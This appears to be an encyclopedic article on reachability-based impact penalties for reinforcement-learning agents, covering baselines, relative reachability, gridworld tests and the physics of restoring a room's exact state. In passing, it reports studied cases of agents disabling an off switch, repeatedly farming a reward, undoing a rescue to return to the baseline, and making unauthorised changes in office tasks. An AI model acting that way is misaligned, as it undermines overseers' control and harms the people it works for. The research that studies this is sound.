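# Reachability-based impact measures and the problem of restoring the world's exact earlier state

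## Side effects, states and impact penalties

An impact measure is a formula for how much an artificial agent has changed its surroundings. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by collecting numerical reward, designers subtract the measure from the reward so that the agent does its task without needless damage. Reachability-based measures count it as damage when the agent makes situations hard or impossible to reach, including, in the simplest versions, the situation the world was in before the agent acted. No agent can keep that exact situation reachable, because nobody can put every air molecule in a room back where it was. Whether such a measure works therefore depends on how much detail its designer includes when describing the world.

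### The vase and the omelette

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over without any malfunction, because the straight path is quicker and the reward does not depend on the vase.

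In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pair the vase example with one in which an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a ban on all irreversible actions would prevent the agent from doing its task. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same work, defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. By this definition, breaking the vase is a side effect, because the robot could have walked around it, but breaking the eggs is not.

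Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. A penalty for breaking vases would not stop the robot from shorting out electrical sockets or scraping walls. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) calls such lists of penalties labour-intensive and brittle. The list also gets longer as the agent gets more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a designer who adds "don't kill anyone" to the goal of a powerful system, then has to add a clause about imprisonment, then one about happiness and free will.

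Artificial intelligence researchers already know this difficulty as the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. To specify what an action changes, one also has to specify everything it leaves alone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the frame problem to split the ideal reward in two. One part covers the task, which a designer can think through. The other covers how the agent should treat the rest of the world, where a designer leaves many things out. A general penalty on change is a crude substitute for this second part. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. That seems fair in an ordinary office, but not in one that is on fire.

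Current systems do have the problem, though how often depends on what one counts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also changed something the user had not authorised. Excluding ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first, lowers the figure to 4.1%. The benchmark counts breaches of permission but does not measure the harm they caused. It can count them only because each task comes with a list of permissible changes, whereas impact measures are for situations where nobody has written such a list.

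### The penalised reward

Most work on impact measures uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, in terms the designer chooses. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of a small grid of squares, the state might consist of the positions of the agent and a box. An *action* is a move available to the agent, such as left, right, up or down. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and may involve chance.

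The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, so with γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. The *no-op* is an action that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

With an impact penalty added, the agent's reward at each step becomes

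r(s, a) − β · d(current state; baseline)

Here r(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s. The *baseline* is the state the designer compares the current state with, and the *deviation measure* d is a formula for how far apart the two are. The number β sets how much weight impact has relative to reward.

Some invented figures show what β does. Suppose that walking through the vase saves the robot 2 units of reward, that an omelette is worth 50, and that the broken vase and the broken eggs each have a deviation of 0.3, penalized once. With β at 10, the penalty for either breakage is 3, so the robot takes the detour and the cook makes the omelette, as intended. With β at 5, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 1.5, so the robot walks through it. With β at 200, the penalty for breaking the eggs is 60, so the cook doesn't make the omelette.

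The formula therefore separates intended effects from unintended ones only by whether the reward outweighs the penalty. Nothing in it marks breaking the eggs as part of the task. If the shortcut through the vase were worth 50, the agent would break the vase too. Still, a penalty is more flexible than a prohibition. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an absolute rule against making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette no matter how large the reward.

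Nobody has a principled way to choose the penalty weight β in advance. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. This is reasonable for testing whether any setting works, but a designer who had such a score in practice would not need the penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an agent might accept a huge penalty in exchange for a huge gain, so they would cap the task reward but leave the penalty uncapped.

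### What to compare the world with

The most direct baseline is the *starting state*, the environment as it was when the agent began. Using it doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise, and it works well where only the agent moves. In other environments, Turner and colleagues observe, it can penalise the agent for the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues show a worse consequence in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline may have an incentive to take the dish off the belt. They call this *interference*, where the agent prevents changes that it should leave alone.

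The *inaction baseline*, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, solved the problem of interference. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. (Armstrong and Levinstein use a stricter version, in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the system on.) But the baseline causes a different problem when a vase is heading for the edge of the conveyor belt and the agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the world where the agent did nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and keeps counting at every step. The agent can lift the vase off, collect the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break. Undoing the point of the task in this way to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

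Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive for offsetting. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is now penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the same time as it receives the reward. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world where the vase is already safe, so leaving it there incurs no penalty.

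This baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes its breaking. The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in either, and compare them as they unfold. This catches the falling vase but not every problem. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna posted on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline includes an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it behind itself, even though closing it is a kind of offsetting that people want.

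Doing nothing may also cause harm. For a car on a winding road, a no-op at almost any moment leads to a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent whose impact is measured against that crash would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved, because no available baseline both lets the agent close the door and stops it from putting the vase back on the belt.

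### Keeping a way home

A baseline needs a deviation measure, and reachability looked like a natural candidate because engineers already used it in safe exploration, the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. There, the question is whether the machine can still return to its starting state.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) deals with environments where some mistakes can't be undone. A model helicopter that has crashed cannot recover on its own, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift is stuck there. Most learning algorithms of the time assumed that some policy leads from every state to every other, which would make any mistake reversible. Because flying always carries some risk of a crash, requiring a certain return would keep the helicopter on the ground. The paper therefore requires only a minimum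 probability of return. A policy is safe at level δ if, when someone calls the machine back at a random moment, a return policy exists that gets it to its home state with probability at least δ.

The definition requires a single return policy that works well enough despite the machine's uncertainty about the terrain. Suppose the machine has two maps, each with a 50% chance of being right, and the way back runs left on one and right on the other. A way back certainly exists, but going out is unsafe because the machine does not know which way it is. Determining whether any safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so the method enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check.

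They tested it on a simulated rover crossing a real stretch of Martian terrain, two kilometres by one. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't climb out of. An ordinary exploring agent soon got stuck in one. With the safety level set to 0.98, the rover covered more ground than the ordinary agent did.

Moldovan and Abbeel wanted to protect the robot, but their idea also applies easily to its surroundings. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer return to a room with an intact vase, much as the rover in the crater can no longer return to the plain. Leike and colleagues proposed defining side effects in this way, as the difficulty of returning to an earlier state that people considered desirable. The rule is appealing because it is *value-agnostic*, meaning that it uses no information about what humans care about. The robot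 only has to be able to put things back, without being told about vases, sockets or walls.

### What a state leaves out

In Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars simulation, each state was a square of ground 20 metres on a side. The rover counted as home when it stood anywhere in the home square, regardless of the tracks its wheels would have left on the way. Moldovan and Abbeel could test for return because their description of each state left out nearly everything else about the world.

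A deck of cards illustrates such a choice. If the state is described only as "a full deck", shuffling doesn't change it. If the state is the exact order of the cards, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible states, and a thorough shuffle will almost surely produce a different one. The old order can then be restored only if someone who knows it sorts the cards by hand. Losing the queen of hearts changes the state under either description.

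In physics, a *microstate* is the exact configuration of every particle in a system. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that physicists treat as the same because they share large-scale properties, such as temperature and pressure. In the example, the exact order of the cards corresponds to the microstate, and "a full deck" is the macrostate. The *state representation* is the rule that determines which physical differences make two states different. It can fall between these two levels, for example by recording only the top card or only whether the suits are together.

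The cards themselves don't determine which representation is correct. A shopkeeper checking that a deck is complete doesn't need to know the order, but a conjuror who has spent ten minutes arranging the same deck would lose that work if someone shuffled it. An impact penalty would apply to the shuffle if it were computed with the conjuror's representation, which includes the order, but not if it were computed with the shopkeeper's, which leaves the order out.

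Amodei and colleagues noticed this difficulty when they first sketched penalties of this kind. Their example was a spinning fan, which is a constant environment or a constantly changing one depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance. The problem rarely arises in a gridworld, because its designer has already decided that only the agent, the box and the walls exist. In a real room, the designer still has to decide what to include. If the robot carries the box across the room, goes around the vase, and later brings the box back to within a millimetre of where it stood, the carpet is slightly more worn, there is dust in new places, and the air has moved. Whether the room is in the same state as before depends on whether the designer counts these changes.

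## How reachability becomes a penalty

Suppose the designer has fixed the list of states for the room. To turn reachability into a penalty, the designer then needs a number for how easily the agent could get from any state on the list to any other. Krakovna and colleagues build two penalties from this number. The simpler one depends only on how easily the agent could return to the baseline, and it stops working once a task requires an irreversible step. The other depends on how easily the agent could reach each state on the list.

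### Reachability as a number

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under a given policy, and E is the expected value, or the average over random outcomes. The discount γ works as it does for rewards, though the designer can set it separately. If the agent is certain to reach y in three steps and γ is 0.99, the reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97. If the agent can never reach y, N is infinite and the reachability is 0.

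Because of the maximum, reachability describes what the agent could do if it dropped its task and headed for y by the best available policy, whatever it actually does next. It equals the value of the best policy for an agent whose only reward is 1 for arriving at y, so standard reinforcement-learning methods can compute it. They use a recursive form:

R(x; y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y), for x ≠ y

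R(y; y) = 1

The sum runs over all possible next states z, and p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. A program starts with 1 for y and 0 for every other state, then repeatedly applies the formula to every state. After the first pass, states from which one action is certain to lead to y have a reachability of 0.99. After the second, states two such steps away have about 0.98. The program stops when the numbers no longer change.

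When γ is 1, the time taken to reach y doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y. In a deterministic world, it is either 1 or 0.

Undiscounted and discounted reachability can give different penalties for the same damage. Suppose a robot has broken a vase and has two ways to mend it. Quick glue takes one step and works 90% of the time, but a failure ruins the vase for good. Careful work takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The undiscounted reachability of the intact vase is 1, because careful work is certain to restore it. With γ at 0.99, careful work gives about 0.82 and quick glue about 0.89, so the discounted reachability is 0.89. The penalty for the breakage is therefore 0 without discounting and 0.11 with it. An undiscounted penalty applies only to changes the agent can't reliably undo, while a discounted one also applies to changes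 that take time to undo. Krakovna used a mended vase to make the same point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). At γ = 0.99, a repair that takes 500 steps leaves a reachability below 0.01, so the penalty is almost as large as if the vase could never be repaired.

Reachability has a direction. One careless step can break an intact vase, and it may be impossible to restore it. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the first version of the work, contrasts this with penalties based on the distance between two states, which is the same both ways. Such a penalty is as large for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe.

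### One broken vase or a hundred

The *unreachability penalty* is one minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state:

d(current; baseline) = 1 − R(current; baseline)

The penalty is 0 when the agent is at the baseline state and 1 when no policy can ever get it there. When the baseline is the starting state, the measure takes an older requirement from safe exploration, that the agent must still be able to return to where it started, and makes it a penalty instead of a constraint.

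A single irreversible action is enough to reach the maximum penalty. Breaking one vase reduces the reachability of the starting state to 0 and raises the penalty to 1, and breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna calls this a "what the hell effect". It matters because many useful tasks require irreversible actions. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that a cooking agent would receive the same penalty for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, so once it has broken an egg, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid starting a fire.

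A penalty in this condition is *saturated*, meaning that it is the same for all actions that change anything and so cannot be used to rank them. The stepwise inaction baseline only partly fixes this. That baseline moves along with the agent, so each new action that breaks something adds another 1 to the penalty, but a shove that brings down a shelf of a hundred vases still adds the same amount as one that brings down a single vase. Krakovna (2019), in *Measuring side effects*, calls the missing property *granularity*, meaning that more disruption should bring a higher penalty.

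### Counting the states cut off

*Relative reachability* supplies the granularity by looking at all the states at once:

d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

For every state s, the formula compares how reachable s would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. It adds up only the decreases and divides the total by |S|, the number of states. (The 2018 version didn't divide.) In a deterministic world with no discounting, the result is the fraction of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

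Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases and an agent whose task is to do nothing. The agent can break either vase but can't mend them, so there are four states. Suppose it has broken vase 1. The table gives the undiscounted reachability of each state from the agent's current state and from two possible baselines, followed by the loss against each baseline.

| State s | From now (only vase 1 broken) | From "only vase 2 broken" | From "both intact" | Loss against "only vase 2 broken" | Loss against "both intact" |
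|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the agent has broken only vase 1 and the baseline is the state with both vases intact, the agent can no longer reach two of the four states, and the penalty is 1/2. If it then breaks vase 2, it also loses the state where only vase 1 is broken, and the penalty rises to 3/4. If it has broken only vase 1 but the baseline is the state where only vase 2 is broken, the penalty is 1/4. That baseline would apply if, for example, the agent stopped a cat from knocking over vase 2 but broke vase 1. The unreachability penalty is 1 in all three cases.

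The cat example also shows why the formula cuts off at zero. In the second row of the table, the agent has gained a state it couldn't have reached from the baseline, so the raw difference is 0 − 1 = −1. Without the cut-off, this gain would cancel the loss in the third row, and the penalty would be 0 because the agent saved one vase and broke another. With the cut-off, gains count as 0 and don't reduce the penalty for losses.

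Discounting changes the figures only slightly. Against the baseline with both vases intact, the penalty becomes (1 + γ)/4, because the state where only vase 2 is broken was one step away, so its reachability was γ rather than 1. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is 0.4975 instead of 0.5.

The 2020 paper derives nearly the same formula from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase rules out any later task that needs the vase. Nobody knows what the next task will be, so Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal. They imagine two agents heading for that goal, one from the current state and one from the baseline. The agent that starts from the current state gets its reward only once both have reached the goal.

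If the two agents need n and n′ steps, the reward is γ^max(n, n′), which is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′. The relative reachability penalty is γ^n′ minus that reward. The agent can't affect γ^n′, which depends only on the baseline, so in a deterministic world the two schemes give it the same incentives. The penalty's cut-off at zero corresponds to the rule that whichever agent reaches the goal first has to wait for the other. The agent gets no extra reward for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been anyway, so it has no reason to take food away from a human to keep tasks involving the food possible.

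However, a penalty that ignores gains may not stop an agent from disabling its off switch. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, describes an environment where the agent can disable a switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. Agents with the truncated penalty disabled the switch, while those whose penalty counted both gains and losses did not. But penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about improvements that people want.

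Relative reachability also loses sensitivity to further damage faster than the two-vase example suggests. With a hundred vases there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and each broken vase halves the number the agent can still reach. The penalty is 1/2 after the first broken vase, 3/4 after the second, and 1 − 1/2^k after the k-th. The tenth raises it only from 0.998 to 0.999. With β at 10, breaking the first vase reduces the agent's reward by 5, and breaking the tenth reduces it by about 0.01. Each additional broken vase always increases the penalty, but after the first few the increase is too small to outweigh even a minor reward. The increases shrink this quickly because the penalty is averaged over states rather than over vases.

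### Box, Sushi and Vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in three gridworlds in 2018 and revised the experiments in 2019. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it after every step. In the revised version, the agent trained for 10,000 episodes (runs from start to finish), and the team repeated each test with 20 random seeds. They measured the results with the same hidden score they used to pick β from a grid of values. On this score, 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is the behaviour they feared.

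The Box environment comes from a test set by Leike and colleagues. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. In the 2018 version, reaching the goal added 50 points and each move subtracted 1. The shortest path took five moves and the longer one seven, so the penalty had to outweigh a 2-point advantage.

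The unreachability penalty scored 0 in Box, and relative reachability scored close to 1. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can walk around and push the box back, but the agent then stands on the wrong side of the box, and the two can't both return to where they started. Every path to the goal therefore makes the starting state unreachable and gets the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shortest one. Relative reachability still gives the paths different penalties, because pushing the box into the corner makes every state where the box is anywhere else unreachable.

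So exact return fails even in a world of a few squares, because of a detail that nobody minds. If the state recorded only the box's position, the agent could restore it after a push to the right but not after a push into the corner, and even the unreachability penalty would differ between the two pushes. In the interview on AXRP, Krakovna granted that the problem might look like an artefact of the toy environment, but she thought it reflected a real fact, that irreversibility comes in degrees.

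The Sushi environment, set in a conveyor-belt restaurant, tests for interference. The agent can reach its goal square, which is unrelated to the sushi, in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability scored 0 because the agent removed the dish to keep states with sushi reachable. With the inaction baselines, the agent left the dish on the belt.

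The unreachability penalty with the same starting-state baseline scored about 0.8 in Sushi, roughly the same as an agent with no penalty. The belt moves after every action and never runs backwards, so the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and subtracts the same amount at every step, so the high score doesn't show that the simpler measure works. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says that the agent avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". The score probably falls short of 1 because nothing steers the agent away from the route that takes the sushi.

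This result also reversed one from the 2018 version, in which an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start did take the sushi off the belt. That version of Sushi had no reward of its own, which kept the learning from converging, so the team added the goal square. Krakovna said on AXRP that the constant penalty was an artefact of the gridworld and that Sushi doesn't quite demonstrate what reversibility penalties do wrong. But a real room also contains processes that, like the belt, run only one way.

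Vase tests whether the agent offsets its rescue of the vase by putting it back on the belt. Undiscounted penalties gave the agent no reason to do this, because a rescued vase can still be broken later, so the rescue makes no states unreachable. Discounted penalties failed when combined with the inaction baseline. The broken-vase states take a few more steps to reach after the rescue than from that baseline, and this small loss of reachability was enough to make the agent put the vase back.

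Krakovna has since become less enthusiastic about this test. She told the AXRP podcast that in the first version, the agent collected the reward repeatedly by moving the vase off the belt and back on. The team stopped this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She now thinks the problem is largely that the task reward is given once for rescuing the vase, when it should be given for the vase being intact.

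The tests revealed two kinds of fault. The baseline caused interference and offsetting, though a different deviation measure could sometimes reduce them. The failure in Box occurred with every baseline because it came from the deviation measure. The team behind attainable utility, a related measure based on reward functions instead of states, ran much the same comparison with its own code and got similar results, except for one baseline in the off-switch environment. A programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation. These results don't show how the penalties would perform in other environments, because the researchers built or chose each gridworld to bring out one particular fault and already knew the right behaviour.

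The 2020 paper added two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. In both, the agent had to collect coins that vanished when picked up, so every solution was irreversible. An agent rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable left every box stuck in both the two-box and three-box versions, as did an agent with no such reward. The future-task method left none stuck in the two-box version, but the exact calculation ran out of memory in the three-box version.

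### What the calculation requires

A rough count shows why adding one more box made the problem too large. A room with 20 free squares, two boxes and two coins has up to 13,680 states, counting the possible positions of the agent and boxes and whether each coin is still there. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or about 190 million values. With a third box and a third coin, there are up to 155,040 states and about 24 billion pairs.

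Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small neural network to estimate the value for any pair of states, using random samples from a store of 100 states the agent had visited. The network could handle the larger warehouse, where the agent using it left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. But it was less reliable than the exact method. In Box, where the exact method never failed, the agent with the network caused the side effect in about a fifth of episodes.

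In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues list two further requirements among the method's limits. The agent has to know all the states in advance, because it receives no penalty for making a state unreachable if it doesn't know about that state, and so it will keep causing side effects while it learns. It also needs a simulator to work out what state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. For the first problem, they suggest computing the penalty over a set of representative states, which the agent could find by learning extra policies, each for reaching a different state.

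The average also counts all states equally, a limit that a faster computer wouldn't remove. In a room with a vase and a light switch, each independent of everything else, breaking the vase makes half of all states unreachable. Jamming the switch in the "on" position does too, so both actions carry a penalty of 1/2. Because people care about keeping some states reachable much more than others, Krakovna and her co-authors propose giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. The penalty would then no longer be value-agnostic.

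The measure also considers only how long it takes to reach a state. A state one step away has nearly full reachability even if that step would lose the agent a lot of reward. And Krakovna notes that people may object to some changes that leave every state reachable. A robot that rearranged all the furniture overnight would receive no penalty under the undiscounted measure if it could put everything back.

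Later work has not always started from relative reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for instance, builds on attainable utility instead.

### How it differs from empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure of how many options an agent has. Salge, Glackin and Polani, in *Empowerment* (2013), define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry. An agent has high empowerment if its choice of actions could make a large and predictable difference to what it later observes.

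In a world with distinct states and no chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, a result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) repeats from earlier work. With both vases intact, the agent can reach four states and has 2 bits of empowerment. With one broken, it can reach two states and has 1 bit, and with both broken it has none. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore be careful with vases. It would also have a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because empowerment involves no comparison with what would have happened anyway.

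One repair is to penalise only the drop in empowerment from a baseline, but this can miss side effects because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not on which ones. In the case of the cat, the current state and the baseline each have one broken vase and 1 bit of empowerment, so the drop is 0, whereas the relative reachability penalty is 1/4. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. The agent's empowerment may stay the same, in which case it would receive no penalty for the broken vase.

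In 2018 they had also objected that empowerment ignores how long it takes to reach a state, so it has no counterpart to the discounted penalty. Ji and colleagues use a version that depends on time. It measures the agent's influence at a random later moment, and a discount factor sets how far away that moment is on average. They prove that in a finite world, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new task, provided that no kind of task is more likely than another. The guarantee fails when the states form a continuum, where an agent can have unlimited empowerment and still be barely able to adapt.

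Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, find a similar gap for AI assistants that try to empower a human user. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment can prefer an interface with many controls that serve none of the user's possible goals over one that lets the user attain every goal. Ruiz-Serra et al. compare empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of goals, each of which can be a set of states rather than a single state. The measure estimates how likely the user would be to attain each goal if they tried, and the overall score is the logarithm of a sum over the goals. The recursive formula for a single goal is close to the one for R(x; y), except that it uses a model of how the user actually behaves instead of the best possible policy. Someone has to write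 down the list of goals before using the measure.

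## Why the exact earlier state cannot be restored

The gridworlds contained no air, but a designer could add it to the state without changing the formulas. Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility, raised the problem in 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase*, which he posted as TurnTrout. The post was about whitelisting, a method that penalises every change missing from an approved list. He argued that relative reachability, taken literally, would fail in the real world even with a perfect simulator and unlimited computing power, because entropy may prevent the universe from returning to the same configuration. He added that Krakovna and colleagues were not proposing to use it literally.

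Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) showed that an agent that keeps its initial state reachable can reduce the best result available under the designer's true reward only by a limited amount, whatever that reward is. Roughly, the worst it can do is waste the time needed to return to that state and start again. But the paper also notes that irreversible dynamics often prevent an agent from keeping its initial state reachable, and then this guarantee is lost.

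Turner makes this remark in one sentence of his post. A calculation for an ordinary room shows how large the obstacle is and that entropy is only part of it.

### The air in one room

A room five metres by four, with a ceiling at two and a half metres, holds 50 cubic metres of air. McGraw Hill's *Mean Free Path*, a textbook supplement, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre of air at 20 °C and normal pressure, so the room holds about 1.25 × 10²⁷. A nitrogen molecule is 0.36 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. On average it travels 69 nanometres, about 190 times its width, before it hits another molecule. This takes 0.14 nanoseconds, so each molecule has about seven billion collisions a second. CSU East Bay's *Mean Free Path*, a chemistry course page, gives nearly the same figures for 25 °C.

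A robot with a cross-section of half a square metre that walks five metres pushes aside 2.5 cubic metres of air, or about 6 × 10²⁵ molecules, and its draught stirs the rest of the air in the room. Even if the robot had a record of every molecule's earlier position and velocity and could put back a billion molecules a second, restoring all the air in the room would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. The attempt would also fail because other molecules would knock the first one off course before the robot had placed the second.

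The robot would therefore have to restore all the molecules at the same instant, or set them moving so that their collisions later brought them to the right places, which would require predicting those collisions.

### How a small error grows

Molecules bounce off one another roughly as balls do. If a ball arrives slightly to one side of its intended path, it hits a different part of the other ball's curved surface and leaves at a different angle, so it gets further off course as it travels.

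Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, shows how sensitive such paths are by simulating a ball on a square table four metres wide, with a round post of radius one metre in the middle. He ran the simulation twice from the same starting point, making the post's radius 10⁻³⁵ metres larger the second time. The two paths looked the same for 29 bounces off the post, which took about nine seconds at 20 metres a second, and then diverged. A real ball would have stopped by then, but friction does not slow molecules in this way.

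Givental estimates how fast an error grows in a gas. An error δ in the point where two molecules touch changes the angle at which they separate by about δ/d, where d is the diameter of a molecule. Over a free flight of length l, this becomes a sideways error of about δ · l/d at the next collision. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about l/d, which is 190 with the textbook figures and 300 with Givental's rounder ones.

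Suppose the robot gets a molecule's direction wrong by 10⁻³⁰ radians. A beam of light with that error would miss its target by less than a millimetre after crossing the observable universe. Each collision multiplies the error by 190, so it grows to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ radians after five collisions and 6 × 10⁻⁸ after ten. After thirteen collisions, which take 1.8 nanoseconds, the error is about 0.4 radians, or more than 20 degrees.

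The factor of 190 is a rough estimate because free flights vary in length and a collision can occasionally shrink an error. Givental thinks the effective factor is several times smaller than his 300, and repeats the estimate with a factor of 10. At that rate, an error of 10⁻³⁰ becomes large after 30 collisions, or about four nanoseconds. Because the growth is exponential, neither the exact factor nor the robot's precision matters much. With a factor of 190, aiming a billion times more accurately postpones the failure by only four collisions, or about half a nanosecond.

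More careful calculations also show exponential growth. In *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities*, van Zon followed two almost identical gases of hard balls and found that the difference between them grows exponentially, in close agreement with computer simulations. *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents* gives the growth rate as proportional to the collision frequency times a logarithm that increases as the gas gets thinner. Molecules in a thinner gas collide less often, but they travel further between collisions, so each collision magnifies the error more.

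If the robot takes five seconds to walk across the room, each air molecule collides about 36 billion times. To trace the air through those collisions, the robot would have to know every molecule's starting position to about 80 billion decimal places. Givental notes that, according to physicists, decimal places beyond about the 35th have no physical meaning for a length in metres.

Even perfect knowledge of the room would not be enough, because the room is not isolated. Givental repeats an example from the physicist Michael Berry, in which the gravity of electrons at the edge of the visible universe makes the collisions in a fluid unpredictable after several dozen of them. Hammett, in a short introduction to chaos, gives about 60 collisions for air and a single electron. Sixty collisions take less than ten nanoseconds. (On a larger scale, the same kind of growth is behind the butterfly effect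 in weather.)

Quantum mechanics makes the earlier state even harder for the robot to restore. A particle can't have an exact position and an exact momentum at once, so it is always somewhat uncertain where two molecules will collide. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated how many collisions it takes for this uncertainty to become as large as the colliding objects themselves. They got 25 for bumper cars and 8 for billiard balls. For air they got less than one, meaning that the uncertainty exceeds the size of a molecule before the first collision. They assumed that air molecules travel about five times farther between collisions than the textbook figure, but with the textbook figure the uncertainty is still about 1.3 nanometres, more than three times the width of a molecule.

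*Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics* (2021) similarly concludes that the molecules of a thin gas soon become entangled and spread out, even if each starts in a definite place. The list of exact positions and velocities that the robot was supposed to work from could never have existed. The exact state of the air is a quantum state of the whole gas, which no measurement on a single roomful of air can fully reveal.

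### Restoring the temperature, restoring the molecules

Restoring a macrostate is much easier. After the robot's walk, the draughts die down within minutes, and the temperature and pressure return close to their earlier values. A cooler can remove any heat the robot added.

It takes more work if a partition holds all the air in one half of the room, at twice normal pressure, and the robot opens it. The air spreads out and will not go back by itself. A piston can push it back, and at constant temperature the least work this takes is

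W = N · k · T · ln 2

N is the number of molecules, T is the temperature in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The 2 appears because the volume halves. For the 1.25 × 10²⁷ molecules in this room, the result is 3.5 million joules, or about one kilowatt-hour, which an ordinary electric heater uses in half an hour.

The entropy of a macrostate is k times the logarithm of the number of microstates it contains. When the partition opens, each of the N molecules has twice as much space, so the number of microstates is multiplied by 2 to the power N. Only about one in 10^(3.8 × 10²⁶) of these microstates has every molecule in the original half, so nobody sees the air return there on its own.

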